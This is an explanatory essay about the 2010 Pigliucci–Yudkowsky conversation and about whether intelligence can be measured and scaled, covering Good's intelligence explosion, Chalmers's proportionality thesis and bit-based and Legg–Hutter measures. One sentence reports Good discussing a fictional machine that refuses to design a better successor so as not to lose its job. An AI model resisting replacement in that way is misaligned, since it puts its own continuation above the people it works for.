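# Pigliucci's objection that intelligence cannot be scaled, and Yudkowsky's reply

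## The 2010 conversation between Pigliucci and Yudkowsky

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect each generation of machines to design a more intelligent one, until human beings fall far behind. Whether that could happen depends partly on whether intelligence is a single measurable quantity that a machine could have more and more of, or whether that idea is confused. In May 2010 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the prospect with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who was sceptical of it, on Bloggingheads.tv, a website for recorded video conversations between two people. The site ran the conversation in its "Science Saturday" series as "The Great Singularity Debate".

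Pigliucci came to philosophy from evolutionary biology. He has a doctorate in each, according to a later interview, Singularity Weblog's *Accompany science and technology with a good dose of philosophy*, and in 2010 he was teaching philosophy at the City University of New York. He also wrote a blog, Rationally Speaking, where he criticized what he considered bad science and bad arguments. He had recently begun criticizing transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and had discussed it in an earlier diavlog.

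Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to build a self-improving AI, and his technical work concerned how a program could rewrite itself and keep its original goals. In late 2008 he had debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Their long series of blog posts now fills most of a book by the two of them. Yudkowsky had also founded LessWrong, a group blog about rationality, where many of the people who watched him talk with Pigliucci commented on the conversation.

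### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea under discussion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. He had a short version of it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959): once a machine is good enough, people can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly like this:

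1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

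The early steps of Good's argument follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If people designed the first one, a machine that is better than people at design can make something better than itself. Repeating the process is harder to justify, because it depends on two assumptions that Good did not defend at length.

One assumption of Good's argument is that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't need a scale, because it requires the machine to be better than human beings at every intellectual activity. But if the machine builds a successor that is better at mathematics and worse at languages, nobody can say whether the successor is more intelligent without some way of weighing one activity against another, which the definition doesn't provide. Perhaps only skill at designing machines matters for the argument. That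 would reduce the weighing problem but not remove it, since designing machines takes many skills.

The other assumption is that the increase in intelligence can sustain itself. Even if intelligence could be measured perfectly, the second machine might improve on the first by a good margin, the third on the second by half that margin, and so on. Each generation would be better than the last, but the series would level off a short way above where it began. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but Yudkowsky acknowledged in a later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that many people have since doubted it.

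Good's closest thing to evidence was a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could have ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation, and he already assumed that spending more would buy more intelligence. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could instead improve itself by gradually acquiring new equipment.

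In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, Good called it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast had failed by 2010. The failure is evidence that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't show what would happen once one existed.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

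By the time of the diavlog, people were using the word "singularity" for many things besides Good's intelligence explosion. In a 2007 post for MIRI's blog, Yudkowsky had sorted the uses into three schools and set out a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim for each.

He called the first school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the coming decades will bring more change than the past ones did. In the strong form, technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the school's best-known advocate.

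Event Horizon is the school of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who coined the term "singularity" in this sense. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the result will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that result, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as it is, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing chess at its level.

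The remaining school is the Intelligence Explosion, whose advocates Yudkowsky named as Good and himself. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that makes minds smarter creates a feedback loop. For instance, people with computer interfaces in their brains would probably use their greater intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong form of the claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

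The phrase "more than one" matters because a fairly small difference in this number separates a helpful boost from an explosion. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. A single improvement then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … improvements. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and only physics would stop the growth. In 2010 nobody had measured *k* or anything like it. The words "of similar size" also bring back the question about meaning, because they assume that someone could compare the sizes of two improvements in intelligence.

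Yudkowsky separated the schools because their core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. A forecast that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 contradicts Vinge, who thinks the period after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable. It also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which progress would speed up sharply once the minds doing the research ran at the speed of transistors.

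Pigliucci was not persuaded that the schools can be separated. In April 2011, answering readers under his blog post *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Pigliucci (2011) wrote that he could not see how there could be an intelligence explosion without accelerating change. In one sense he was right, since an explosion would itself be a case of acceleration. But Good's argument does not start from any historical trend. It would be exactly as strong or as weak if technology advanced slowly until someone built the first ultraintelligent machine. Criticism of Kurzweil's curves, which made up most of Pigliucci's post, therefore leaves Yudkowsky's position largely unaffected.

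### What the two men discussed

Viewers' accounts on LessWrong give the outline of the conversation. Yudkowsky began with three definitions of the singularity, presumably the ones from 2007. The two then discussed strong AI, the idea that a machine could have real intelligence rather than a good imitation of it. As one viewer remembered it, Yudkowsky held that a machine that solves problems over a broad enough range of areas is intelligent, because that is what the word means. Pigliucci argued that such a machine might simulate intelligence without having any.

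Early on, Pigliucci turned the discussion to consciousness. He argued that the only known intelligence, in humans and to a lesser degree in some other animals, is accompanied by consciousness, and that nobody knows how the brain produces it. He therefore very much doubted that a computer simulating a brain would be conscious, while Yudkowsky thought it very likely. Pigliucci returned several times to an analogy with photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate without producing any sugar. The blog post *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes him on this. Another viewer recalled him suggesting that a mind might need carbon to work, and later that an AI might examine its own goals and decide to change them. The two men also discussed uploading human minds into computers.

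None of these viewers mentions Pigliucci arguing that intelligence cannot be measured or scaled up. He did hold something like that view. Six months earlier, in a blog post about a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, he had complained that intelligence is very hard to measure and is different from computing power. He may have repeated the complaint to Yudkowsky without any viewer commenting on it, since people tend to post about whatever annoyed them most. But his own recollection suggests that he did not. When a reader asked him in April 2011 what he had been trying to argue in the diavlog, Pigliucci gave two points, neither of them about measurement: the difference between simulating a thing and the thing itself, and his suspicion of "substrate neutrality", the view that a mind could run on any suitable material. He compared the second point to speculation about life based on silicon,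 whose chemistry is far more limited than carbon's.

Later descriptions of the event make it easy to confuse the two complaints. In January 2013, MIRI's *New Transcript* announced that the volunteers Ethan Dickinson and Patrick Stevens had transcribed the conversation, and gave its subject as the intelligence explosion. MIRI's index of transcripts lists it as a conversation "on consciousness and uploading", which is much closer to what viewers remembered. Someone who knew only the 2013 title and the 2009 blog post could easily suppose that Pigliucci had raised the scaling objection with Yudkowsky in person and received an answer.

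The difference matters for Good's argument. Good's definition concerns what a machine can do, not whether it has experiences. Even if Pigliucci was right that a computer could only simulate intelligence, the computer would still meet the definition if it designed better machines than any engineer could. The objection about measurement is a stronger challenge to Good's argument, because without a definite sense of "more intelligent" it is unclear what would increase in an intelligence explosion. Pigliucci had made that objection in writing, and Yudkowsky apparently did not have to deal with it on camera.

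### How viewers received it

Most of the people who wrote about the diavlog were sympathetic readers of Yudkowsky's own site, so their verdicts should be discounted accordingly. One found it entertaining but not especially enlightening, and thought the two men had mostly talked past each other, with Pigliucci offering analogies that made sense for consciousness and Yudkowsky explaining why they made no sense for intelligence. This viewer put some of the blame on Yudkowsky for not making Pigliucci say which of the two he meant. Others were harsher. One called Pigliucci's views so weak and incoherent that the conversation was painful to watch. Another thought he was stuck on whether a computer could have *human* intelligence, which hardly anyone on the other side was claiming.

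Other reactions were milder. The viewer who gave the fullest account of the conversation, and who claimed no expertise, found Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence reasonable but wished the two had spent longer on it. This viewer was also glad to see a well-known sceptic talking to transhumanists at all, and thought Pigliucci had enjoyed himself. In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter agreed with Pigliucci on one point, objecting that Yudkowsky's answer to the photosynthesis analogy assumed what was in dispute.

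In April 2011, a reader on Pigliucci's own blog made the same charge as some of Yudkowsky's readers, that Pigliucci had conflated intelligence with consciousness. The charge carries more weight because this reader said he agreed with Pigliucci most of the time. The reader thought Pigliucci had won rhetorically but had hardly engaged with Yudkowsky, and had spent most of the time arguing against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of.

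Another reader had asked Pigliucci to leave Kurzweil alone and take on Yudkowsky's version of the singularity. The reader found its conclusion implausible, although every step seemed to add up. Pigliucci promised to look into it, but added that he "wasn't impressed" by Yudkowsky either, linking to the diavlog as proof. He answered the charge of incoherence by joking that he had at least won on rhetoric, then said that the incoherent idea was mind uploading, at least as its supporters had presented it. He complained that transhumanists had done nowhere near enough work in philosophy of mind and cognitive science to show that uploading could be done, though he had never said that it was impossible in principle.

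## Pigliucci's case that intelligence is not a quantity to be increased

Pigliucci made the objection about measurement on his blog, Rationally Speaking, in November 2009, the day after he heard David Chalmers speak at the City University of New York. In the talk, Chalmers tried to restate Good's argument with every premise spelled out. Pigliucci mocks Chalmers's haircut and jumps from one complaint to another, but several of his complaints together make a serious case against treating intelligence as something machines could have more and more of.

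Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in full the following year. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human being, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human being. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human being as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
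3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", which led Pigliucci to complain that the argument amounts to saying that something is true unless something else proves it false. But the published definition of a defeater is narrower, covering only what stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to try. If machines lacked the ability to design better machines, that would not count as a defeater, and Chalmers would be wrong.

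The strongest version of Pigliucci's own case goes roughly like this:

1. Growth in computing power is not growth in intelligence.
2. Nobody can extrapolate a trend reliably without understanding its cause, and nobody understands the cause of intelligence.
3. Intelligence has no agreed definition.
4. Without a quantitative measure of intelligence, nobody can tell AI, AI+ and AI++ apart.
5. So the predicted rise from AI to AI++ has no clear meaning, and the growth of computing power is no evidence for it.

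### Computing power and extrapolation

Pigliucci defended the first premise in the comments under his post. If computing power were the same thing as intelligence, he wrote, Deep Blue would be vastly more intelligent than Garry Kasparov, the world champion it defeated, when it was only better at chess. A reader objected that Deep Blue was not even better at chess, since it had lost its first match against Kasparov and most grandmasters thought it won the second only because he took uncharacteristic risks. Pigliucci accepted the correction but said his point still held, because computers had far more computing power than brains and could match people at particular tasks, yet were nowhere near intelligent.

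The example shows that being very good at one task is not intelligence, but it shows much less about computing power. Another reader denied that any computer of 2009 could match a brain, comparing the 730 million transistors of an Intel processor with the brain's hundred billion neurons. Pigliucci answered that neurons don't work anything like transistors. That is true, but it also weakens his own claim that computers had overtaken brains in computing power. If nobody knows how many transistors do the work of a neuron, nobody knows whether computers had overtaken brains, and their lack of intelligence in 2009 is weak evidence about how much computing power intelligence takes.

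Chalmers can accept the premise anyway. He treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. He also calls hardware trends a poor guide to when AI will arrive, because he thinks the main bottleneck is software.

In the question period, Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had extrapolated in the talk, and Chalmers denied having used the word. Pigliucci then asked several colleagues, who all remembered him using it. The philosopher Richard Brown, who was also in the audience, replied to Pigliucci in *The Singularity, Again*, on The Brains Blog. Brown couldn't remember whether Chalmers had said "extrapolation", but was sure that the argument did not depend on it. The argument is that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to do at least as well. If they do it by an extendible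 method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, they can go on to AI+ in small steps. The AI+ would then be better than people at designing AI.

Brown describes the structure of the argument correctly, but the steps don't fit together as neatly as he suggests. Not every way of producing intelligence is extendible. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Emulating a brain, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Yet Chalmers came to rely most on emulation. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries, he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role. One of his reasons was Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's point that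 intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if that took extraordinary luck. So the method that best supports the first step does not lead directly to the second. Chalmers answers that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method, which is plausible but is an extra assumption.

Chalmers's argument also still relies partly on extrapolation. He expects AI+ soon after AI partly because every other computational product has become obsolete soon after it appeared. Pigliucci's second premise applies to that trend as much as to any other. The trend is a good guide to AI only if whatever made the other products easy to improve is also true of AI.

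### Whether "G" can replace intelligence

Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define his terms, although one reader of the post linked to a video of the talk and said that Chalmers did define them. The published definitions don't solve the problem, because they all compare one system's intelligence with another's. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument, in this form, assumes that intelligence exists and that systems can be compared by it, and that AI+ and AI++ would otherwise make no sense. He therefore grants Pigliucci's fourth premise, at least to begin with.

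The lack of an agreed definition of intelligence is less damaging than the lack of a measure. People measured temperature long before they understood what heat was, because different thermometers gave roughly the same answer. Similarly, psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Many researchers summarize this pattern with a general factor, called *g*, although Cosma Shalizi, a statistician whom Chalmers cites, argues that *g* is only a statistical artifact. Even if *g* is real in people, a machine may have some of the abilities that go together in humans without having the others. Deep Blue illustrates this better than it illustrates any point about computing power, because it played chess at the highest level and could do nothing else.

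Chalmers's way out is to drop intelligence from the argument. In the talk he had said that he needed only a quantity "G", which Pigliucci ridiculed as an unspecified quantity connected to unspecified abilities by an unspecified function. One reader guessed that G was the psychologists' *g*. In the paper it is closer to the opposite, a device for doing without general intelligence altogether. G can be any ability that feeds on itself in the right way. Let *G*(*x*) be the amount of this ability that a system *x* has, and let *G*′(*x*) be the largest amount that *x* can build into another system. The requirement, a version of what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that whenever *a* has more of the ability than *b*,

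*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).

In words, a designer that is 10 per cent better can build something at least 10 per cent better. If people can build a machine with *r* times their own G, where *r* is more than 1, that machine can build one with at least *r* times its own G. After *n* generations, G has grown by a factor of at least *r*ⁿ. G passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations if *r* is 1.1, and after seven if *r* is 2. Chalmers then adds an ability H that people care about for its own sake, and assumes that a large enough increase in G always increases H. His example is programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H.

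This deals with part of Pigliucci's complaint. The argument no longer depends on a single thing called intelligence, and an opponent can see exactly which relation to deny. But a ranking alone can't establish that increases are "proportionate". One person could score a series of machines, each clearly better at programming than the last, as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Another could score the same machines as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, never reaching 2. Both scales put the machines in the same order, but only the first shows an explosion. Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, and he proposes to allow only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of how much more intelligent one system is than another. Pigliucci could fairly reply that this intuitive sense already assumes the missing measure.

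Chalmers could give a better reply by stating the prediction in terms of H and choosing an H with fixed units, such as the number of hours a machine needs to write a certain program or the number of problems it solves from a fixed list. A prediction about either is definite whatever scale anyone uses for G. Chalmers makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had objected that any human measure of intelligence would be distorted by human concerns. Chalmers answers that even such a measure would capture something people care about, and that a huge increase in it would matter.

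The reply cannot supply evidence that any real ability satisfies the proportionality thesis. Chalmers offers the case of Alan Turing, whose ability to design things was not very different from an average person's, but whose designs included the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is odd because the thesis is about designing better designers, and the computer, though a great invention, was not a better designer than Turing. Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If the gains began at 10 per cent and halved each time, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. In the comments under his April 2011 post, Pigliucci wrote that AI might or might not be able to develop more sophisticated AI, and that there were "very likely" limits. Chalmers also accepts that there are limits, but he thinks it would be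 surprising if human beings were already close to them.

In his response to the commentators, Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument, and that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which to his disappointment none of them had examined. He also repeats a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. A "superteacher" is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teachers teach other teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect that to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. He thinks a defender of Good could say that designing AI is different. Perhaps it is, but somebody would have to discover that about designing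 AI, because it does not follow from the form of the argument.

The philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to doubt that designing AI is different. According to The Brains Blog, he suggested at a seminar on Chalmers's paper that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not explode. Brown thought Chalmers had answered this adequately, but did not repeat the answer. If Block is right, getting better at recognizing faces does little for proving theorems, and each trick has to be developed separately. Chalmers could reply that the trick of designing new tricks is enough. That works if design is a single ability, but if it is another bag of tricks, a machine might improve at some parts of it and soon get stuck on the rest. Chalmers allows for this kind of failure in his paper, where he calls it an open question how closely different abilities go together.

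Block's suggestion is also the best way to turn Pigliucci's complaint into a claim about the world. The complaint that nobody has defined intelligence is a criticism of other people's work, and more work could remove it. Experiments could test the claim that intelligence is many things that do not improve together, which would be a reason to expect no explosion at all.

### Simulated sugar and simulated solutions

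In his 2011 comments, Pigliucci gave a fuller list of what he thought singularity advocates assumed: that intelligence is one kind of thing, that it can be measured on a fairly simple scale, and that it is entirely a matter of computation. He argued against the last of these in the diavlog, using an analogy to photosynthesis. Scientists understand both the chemistry of photosynthesis and its logical steps well, but the logical steps alone don't produce sugar, so Pigliucci concluded that the physical implementation matters too. He thought the same might be true of the brain, which he regarded as an organ like the heart.

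The usual answer is that whether a simulation yields the real thing depends on what the process produces. The blog post *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* points out that the brain's output is information, which is the same in any medium, as a novel is the same in paperback and hardback. A simulated calculator really does add. Likewise, a computer that simulates an engineer designing a bridge produces a real design, and a builder who follows it will get an actual bridge.

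Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, offers a general test of whether a property survives when a system's parts are replaced one by one with parts made of something else, while the pattern of cause and effect among them stays the same. A stomach rebuilt in metal this way would no longer digest anything, because digestion requires particular chemicals. Chalmers argues that belief and learning would survive, since what makes something a belief is the part it plays in the system (along with the system's surroundings, in some cases). A computer that reproduces the pattern will therefore have any property that passes the test, not just a model of it. This includes problem-solving but not photosynthesis.

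Consciousness is a harder case, because it is not obviously a matter of what a state does. Chalmers thinks it passes too. Suppose it does not, and a surgeon installs a silicon circuit beside a circuit of neurons that does the same job, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might change a person's experience of red into one of blue, but the person could never notice or mention the change, because everything in the brain would carry on as before. Chalmers finds that absurd. According to The Brains Blog, the philosopher Jesse Prinz was not convinced. A silicon copy would say it was conscious because Chalmers stipulates that it behaves exactly like the original, and someone who thinks biology matters has no reason to believe that claim.

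No such stalemate arises over problem-solving, because anyone can check whether a solution works. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same distinction in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, where he treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does and consciousness as mostly a matter of being. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, takes Pigliucci's side more broadly and compares all cognition to a furnace, which a computer can simulate without heating anything. The comparison may hold for feelings, but it fails for problem-solving, because a simulated mathematician can produce a valid proof. That is enough for Chalmers's argument, in which he stipulates that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour.

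Pigliucci's own claims were more cautious than the analogy suggests. In the 2011 comments, he doubted substrate neutrality but did not rule out uploading in principle, and he wrote that AI was possible but "far from sure". Later in the thread he said he didn't think uploading was possible, but presumably he meant that it was unlikely in fact and was not retracting his earlier position.

Pigliucci (2013) was still critical of the singularity in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, calling it and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience". *Mind uploading* (Pigliucci, 2014), a chapter written against Chalmers, is mostly about consciousness and personal identity, but two of its arguments would also count against machine intelligence. John Danaher describes both in a critical account for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). One comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held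 that only the mind's specialized, "modular" processes, not its "global" ones, are computational in a strong sense. Danaher complains that Pigliucci cites Fodor's authority without giving Fodor's reasons.

The other argument, which Pigliucci (2013) had already made on his blog, concerns the Church–Turing thesis, a principle about which calculations a simple idealized computer can perform. Pigliucci says that the thesis covers step-by-step procedures, not everything a machine could do, and so does not prove that the mind is a computer. He is right, but the mind could still be one. A reader of SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) added that nobody has found a problem that brains can solve and computers provably cannot. Even if somebody did, Chalmers could reply that his argument does not require AI to be a conventional computer. Engineers could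 build a machine that used whatever process the brain uses. Pigliucci himself called it an "exclusively empirical question" whether silicon neurons could work as well as carbon-based ones.

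## Yudkowsky's reply that intelligence is cross-domain optimization power

One viewer of the diavlog remembered Yudkowsky replying that intelligence means solving a broad enough range of problems, so a computer could have it just as a brain could. The viewer thought this would also make intelligence fairly easy to test, by checking how well a machine solved problems in general. But a broad range of problems is harder to score than a single one, so the reply does not answer Pigliucci's 2009 complaint about measurement.

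Yudkowsky had published a more exact definition in blog posts in October 2008, a year before Pigliucci's complaint. It still answers the complaint better than anything viewers report him saying on camera.

### Steering, range and resources

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He used "optimization" to mean steering events toward outcomes that rank higher in one's own preferences than what would otherwise happen. An asteroid hitting the Earth would have an enormous effect, but an asteroid doesn't steer. If people nudge it off course, it won't correct itself. A tiger does steer, since it follows a person who runs away and waits underneath if the person climbs a tree.

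But the tiger can steer only in the kinds of situation it evolved for, and poisoned meat will defeat it. That is why the definition includes "cross-domain". Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, like the bee, was limited to one domain. It could steer a chessboard better than Kasparov, but if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could neither have foreseen nor prevented that. Yudkowsky did not think any mind could work in every domain, because mathematical theorems rule out a mind that does well in all possible universes, most of which are pure disorder. He thought people do well in orderly surroundings that are not too complicated.

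Yudkowsky added "efficient" mainly because of natural selection, which works across domains, having produced both the bee and the beaver, but only through billions of years of trial and error. He argued in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that human engineers would produce far better designs if they had that much time and that many experiments. For a similar reason, he rejected a senior AI researcher's suggestion that a system's intelligence might be a matter of its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, which he regarded as resources the system uses. He therefore agreed with Pigliucci that computing power is not intelligence, and went further by arguing that a system is less intelligent if it needs more of these resources to get the same result.

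### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on steering. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and some way of saying how large a share of the possibilities each outcome takes up. If the number of outcomes is finite, counting them may be enough. Let *p* be the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved. Then

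optimization power = −log₂ *p* bits.

Suppose a program has to choose one of 1,024 designs for a bridge. If it picks one of the best 4, *p* is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the program scores 8 bits, because 2⁸ is 256. Picking one of the best 32 scores 5 bits, and picking one of the best 256 scores 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of designs that would do at least as well. A program that chose at random would need about 256 tries on average to match the 8-bit result, and about 4 to match the 2-bit one.

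The formula doesn't refer to human abilities, which Yudkowsky considered an advantage over IQ. He imagined the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane using a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon. The formula also doesn't refer to the system's internal workings, so Pigliucci's photosynthesis analogy doesn't affect it.

The score depends heavily on the ranking. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits, and an observer could credit any coin with such a mind. Yudkowsky answers that an observer should infer a preference only if doing so improves predictions enough to justify the added assumption. A 2026 version of the LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky edited, gives the example of playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where it is easy to predict that Carlsen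 will win. That prediction is useful even to someone who has no idea what moves he will make.

Counting outcomes causes more trouble. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pointed out that real solutions are not discrete, so nobody can simply count them. Even when they are discrete, the score depends on which differences matter. Suppose that each of the 4 best bridges comes in 16 colours and the other 1,020 come in only one. If every colour counts as a separate design, 64 of 1,084 designs tie for best, and the program's score falls from 8 bits to about 4, although it has chosen the same bridge. Counting colours would be silly here, but in most real problems nobody knows the sensible way to divide up the possibilities.

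Another commenter compared two tasks that both require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, the digits must alternate. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when a computer reads it as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. But the song is much harder to produce, since a few lines of code can write the alternating digits. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating digits would be harder to find for someone who tried strings at random and learned only whether each had succeeded. People call that task easy because they think of the short program without noticing any effort. This is a fair defence of the formula as a measure of how rare a success is, but it means a bit in one domain may take far more ability than a bit in another.

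Adding efficiency makes the measurement harder. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and Robin Hanson objected that simple division made little sense. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Division gives both the same score. But a trillion random guesses would also get about 40 bits, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. So if a guess takes one operation, the first mind does no better than chance. Matching the second by guessing would take about 10²⁴ tries. Yudkowsky called his division "handwaving" and said that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked.

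### Whether the bits give a single ranking

The same difficulty arises between domains, even if everyone agrees about outcomes and resources. Suppose system A scores 8 bits at designing bridges and 2 bits at planning railway timetables, while system B scores 5 bits at both. If bridges get a weight of 0.7 and timetables 0.3, A's average is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which is higher than B's 5. With the weights reversed, A's average is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8, which is lower than B's. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't supply weights, so it doesn't determine which system is more intelligent.

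A defender might answer that bits are already a common unit and only need adding up. The chance that independent random choices would do at least as well as A in both domains is 1/256 × 1/4, or 1/1,024. For B it is 1/32 × 1/32, also 1/1,024. Both systems would therefore score 10 bits and count as equally intelligent. But adding the bits gives the domains equal weight, and the result depends on what counts as one domain. If passenger timetables and freight timetables are separate domains, and each system does as well at one as at the other, B scores 15 bits and A scores 12.

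The ranking could also cover whole futures instead of separate domains. Each agent would then have a single score, and its own preferences would determine how much bridges matter compared with timetables. But that score would no longer measure intelligence, because a rich agent can bring about unlikely futures that an equally intelligent poor one cannot. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, apparently Hanson, raised this objection about wealth and power. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain.

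If one system is better than another at everything, it ranks higher whatever the weights. For example, a system C that scored 9 bits at bridges and 6 at timetables would rank above both A and B. Yudkowsky was prepared to accept this kind of partial ordering, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires only that.

### Legg and Hutter's weights

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a measure in 2007 that does supply weights. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which Yudkowsky considered close to his own idea. Their formula is

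Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give the agent rewards totaling no more than 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The weight 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves with each extra digit, so simpler environments count more. This weighting is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

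The formula ranks A and B once someone has chosen the reference machine. Suppose A expects a reward of 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in another, and B expects 0.5 in both. If the shortest program for the first environment is two binary digits shorter than the shortest program for the second, the first gets four times the weight. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so A scores higher than B, by 0.68 to 0.5. On a machine where the second environment's program is two digits shorter instead, B scores higher, by 0.5 to 0.32.

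Switching machines can easily have that effect, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take twenty in another. Any of these machines can imitate any other by running a translation program, so the two lengths for an environment never differ by more than a fixed amount. Mathematicians can ignore that amount for many purposes, but in this formula it is in the exponent, so a translation program of only 100 digits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

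According to the LessWrong Wiki, Legg and Hutter considered their definition objective and unbiased. Hibbard (2008) showed that it is unbiased only if one restricts the choice of reference machine. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved a stronger result. For any agent that a computer could run, some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the maximum, and an agent that is optimal on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the measure is subjective. Nobody would choose such machines, and a simple, ordinary one might give sensible rankings, but those rankings would depend partly on people's sense of what is ordinary.

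The formula also leaves out efficiency, since an agent's score does not depend on how much computing it does. In addition, no program can calculate *K* for every environment. In the LessWrong discussion *how to measure optimisation power*, one commenter still preferred Legg's approach, in the form of a practical test called AIQ, and thought Yudkowsky's measure had little practical use. Yudkowsky had already written that nobody could calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and he offered the idea as a standard for judging cruder methods.

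### Yudkowsky's single line of minds

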